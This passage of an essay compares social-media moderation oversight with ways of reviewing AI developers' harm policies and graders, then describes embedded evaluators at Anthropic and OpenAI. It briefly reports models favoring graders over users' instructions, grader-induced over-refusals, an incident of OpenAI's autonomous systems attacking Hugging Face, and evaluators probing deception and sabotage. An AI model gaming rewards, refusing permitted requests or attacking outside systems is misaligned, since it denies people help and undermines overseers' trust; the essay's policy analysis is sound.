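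His other example had worse consequences. In August 2022 an account called Libs of TikTok falsely accused hospitals that treat transgender young people of child abuse, and the hospitals received bomb threats. Twitter's rules banned calling LGBTQ people "groomers", but the account used the word for doctors, who weren't a protected group. Roth's team recommended banning the account. Executives overruled the team because nothing "within the four walls of the tweet" broke a rule. Facebook's rule on subsets had a similar gap.

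Roth argues that platforms have tried to earn trust almost entirely through reliability, meaning they follow their rules even when the result harms users. He also objects that the Oversight Board judges single cases long after the fact. He proposes instead a public editor, a job some newspapers have created, who would work inside the company with some independence, put the public's objections to the staff, and explain the staff's decisions. A public editor could explain a disputed rule once for everyone it affects, which would address the usual objection that platforms make too many decisions to explain. Meta, for example, acted on nearly 2.2 billion accounts and pieces of content in the first quarter of 2023.

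Court-like procedure also has advantages, as Roth's examples illustrate. Removing Teigen's tweet would have been politically convenient, but the three-insult rule, though silly, gave Twitter a reason to refuse the White House. Vaguer rules also soon become more detailed. Roth contrasts Facebook's 18,882-word community standards with the 45 words of rules on mastodon.social, a server on the social network Mastodon, but he acknowledges that staff at newer platforms start writing more detailed guidelines when users demand explanations for bans.

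Sullivan defended the Board on different grounds, arguing that it has shown that a company can test moderation decisions against international human rights law, especially the treaty article on freedom of expression. He regretted that so much attention to one large company had come at the expense of smaller services with different problems.

### Ravi Iyer's argument for better design

Ravi Iyer doubts that better procedures would help much, because he thinks content rules miss too much of the harm. He worked on measuring bullying and hate speech at Meta, and he told Frazier and colleagues that the company could get its numbers quite low, partly because it had defined what it was counting. Users still reported harm that no definition covered, so the company would try to write a better one.

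His main example is how people stir up hatred by spreading news of a crime committed by a member of another group. The story may be true and contain no slur. A rule against sharing such stories would also ban ordinary crime reporting, and a rule based on the poster's motive would require moderators to know what the poster was thinking. The comment "Nice sweater" can likewise be a compliment or part of a bullying campaign.

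Ravi Iyer would rather change the product to reduce harm. A platform can make accounts private by default, limit how many strangers a new user can contact, and recommend friends more carefully. It can also stop recommending any class of content it can't moderate well. To measure progress, he would ask users whether anyone has bullied them, rather than count posts that break the bullying policy.

The argument applies well to some AI products. For example, Meta's ban on romantic role-play with minors was simpler and safer than writing better examples of how sensual a chatbot could be. Surveys would also help, since grading can't detect harm that the criteria leave out.

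But the distinction between rules and design is less clear for a model than for a platform. A policy that sets training rewards shapes the product before anyone uses it, so it is a form of design. A developer also can't avoid judging content, because training has to favor some answers over others. Ravi Iyer's point is strongest against a developer that responds to every complaint by adding another forbidden category.

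### Reasons, figures and outside appeals

The Santa Clara Principles, which academics and advocacy groups published in 2018, asked platforms to release figures on what they remove, tell each affected user why, and offer a real appeal. The principles were voluntary, but the European Union's Digital Services Act later turned much of the same program into law. A platform that removes a post must give its author a statement of reasons, including the rule it applied and whether software made the decision. It must also publish regular reports on its moderation, including indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and undergo a yearly independent audit.

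The act also lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, more than half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). That is far more than the Oversight Board could decide, but the centre's rulings don't bind platforms, which only have to engage in good faith. The centre is still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they carried out its decisions.

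Most of these duties concern what users post, so they apply poorly to a chatbot's refusals. A statement of reasons would be especially hard to write. The developer could name the policy that a refusal resembles, but the model has learned from many scores, and no one may know which ones led to the refusal. The duty to report error rates applies much better, because a developer can measure how accurately a grader applies a policy.

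### Advice from Oversight Board members

Two Board members, Carozza and Nossel (2025), advise AI companies directly in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. They recommend that users be able to object to an answer as false, defamatory or harmful, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. They say companies should bring in human experts during wars and disasters, and use human rights law to set limits on expression, as the Board does. They also want companies to consult outside experts from more countries. OpenAI sells its products in over 150 countries, but every member of its mental health council except one Briton was based in North America.

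Carozza and Nossel called the content policies of language models "paper-thin". Meta AI's published use policy was just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of community standards, and OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out OpenAI's much longer Model Spec and Meta's detailed chatbot standards, which Meta had kept private but which had leaked four months earlier.

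It is also harder than it sounds to meet their demand that a model not regenerate material a company has removed for good reason. A platform can delete a post and block copies, but a developer has to filter the model's answers or retrain it, and the model may still produce the same claim in other words. A filter is probably the quickest remedy for a false accusation against a named person. A complaint about a bad refusal or a one-sided answer is more useful as evidence that a policy or grader needs checking.

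### Substitutes for an appeal

Reward-setting policies need a kind of review that examines the policy and the grader, since no separate decision about each user exists. AI developers could adapt several of the platforms' remedies:

| Remedy | What outsiders could check | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies with a log of changes | What the developer intends and when it changed its mind | Differences between the text and the grader's criteria |
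| Published agreement rates | How often graders match the people who wrote the policy | Mistakes in the policy itself |
| Test cases from outsiders | How the grader treats a disputed kind of answer | Problems nobody thinks to submit |
| Outside review of graders | Criteria, old versions and a sample of scored answers | Anything the developer redacts |

A log of changes would help most if it covered grader criteria as well as public documents. In the invented case of the minister and the corruption inquiry, the public policy never changed, and only a log of the criteria would have shown the new line. Developers could withhold the details of a sensitive entry but still disclose that they had changed it. OpenAI already releases dated versions of its Model Spec, including the October revision.

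A developer that publishes agreement rates should break them down by subject and language, correct them for chance agreement and say who supplied the right answers.

Test cases from outsiders come closest to an appeal. Someone could submit a request, an answer and the verdict they expect under the published policy. The developer would run its grader on the case and, if the grader's verdict differed, send the case to the person who wrote the rule. It would then publish the result and either correct the grader, clarify the rule or explain why the verdict stands. It could also use corrected cases to test later graders.

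Outsiders' knowledge of a subject can make this much more efficient than a random audit. Suppose a grader misreads questions about breastfeeding as sexual, and these make up a fraction f of all requests. The chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is one in 1,000, a developer has to sample about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including even one that is relevant. A breastfeeding charity could find the mistake with its first test case. But people could also use test cases to look for loopholes, so a developer would have to limit submissions on the most dangerous subjects.

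None of these remedies would force a developer to change anything. A board like the Oversight Board could have binding power over a grader's criteria, but its ruling would affect the model only after more training, which could also change other behavior. The board would therefore need the right to test the new model as well as the old one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have recently let some outsiders see much more of their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their publications. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether under the earlier terms, which Jurkovic,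 Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Anthropic can still redact outside reviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but that review drew only on the company's own risk report, so there was less to redact.

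Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on such judgments because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Harm policies are easier to test. A reviewer with the policy, the grader's criteria and a few hundred scored answers could measure agreement today, and others could repeat the test if the developer released the less sensitive answers.

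OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

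Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the largest of the OpenAI projects with a stated team size. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can disclose the refusal.

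| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, its training answers and monitoring records | Own findings, with possible redactions |
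| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Own report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The tasks OpenAI has given these groups don't include reviewing harm policies. The groups are looking for deception, sabotage and attempts to game the reward, so a grader that taught a model to refuse kissing scenes would probably fall outside their work. Their work still involves graders indirectly. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. In the new project, the team will examine whether training rewards subversion, which could lead them to a faulty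 grader, but they won't check whether graders apply the rules on hate speech or self-harm as intended.

Anthropic's arrangements come somewhat closer. Its work with Accenture, described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), includes testing the safeguards on its models, and it also works with SecureBio, a specialist in biological threats. These evaluators could find that a model gives dangerous answers or that a filter fails. But testing a safeguard is different from asking whether the policy behind it is sensible, or whether it makes the model refuse people it should help.

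Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders must see earlier stages of development because tests of a finished model come too late. Such tests would also catch a misread harm policy too late. METR already receives training answers from OpenAI's largest run. It could check the harm policies too if it also had the grader's criteria and scores, and a few people who had written rules for moderators.
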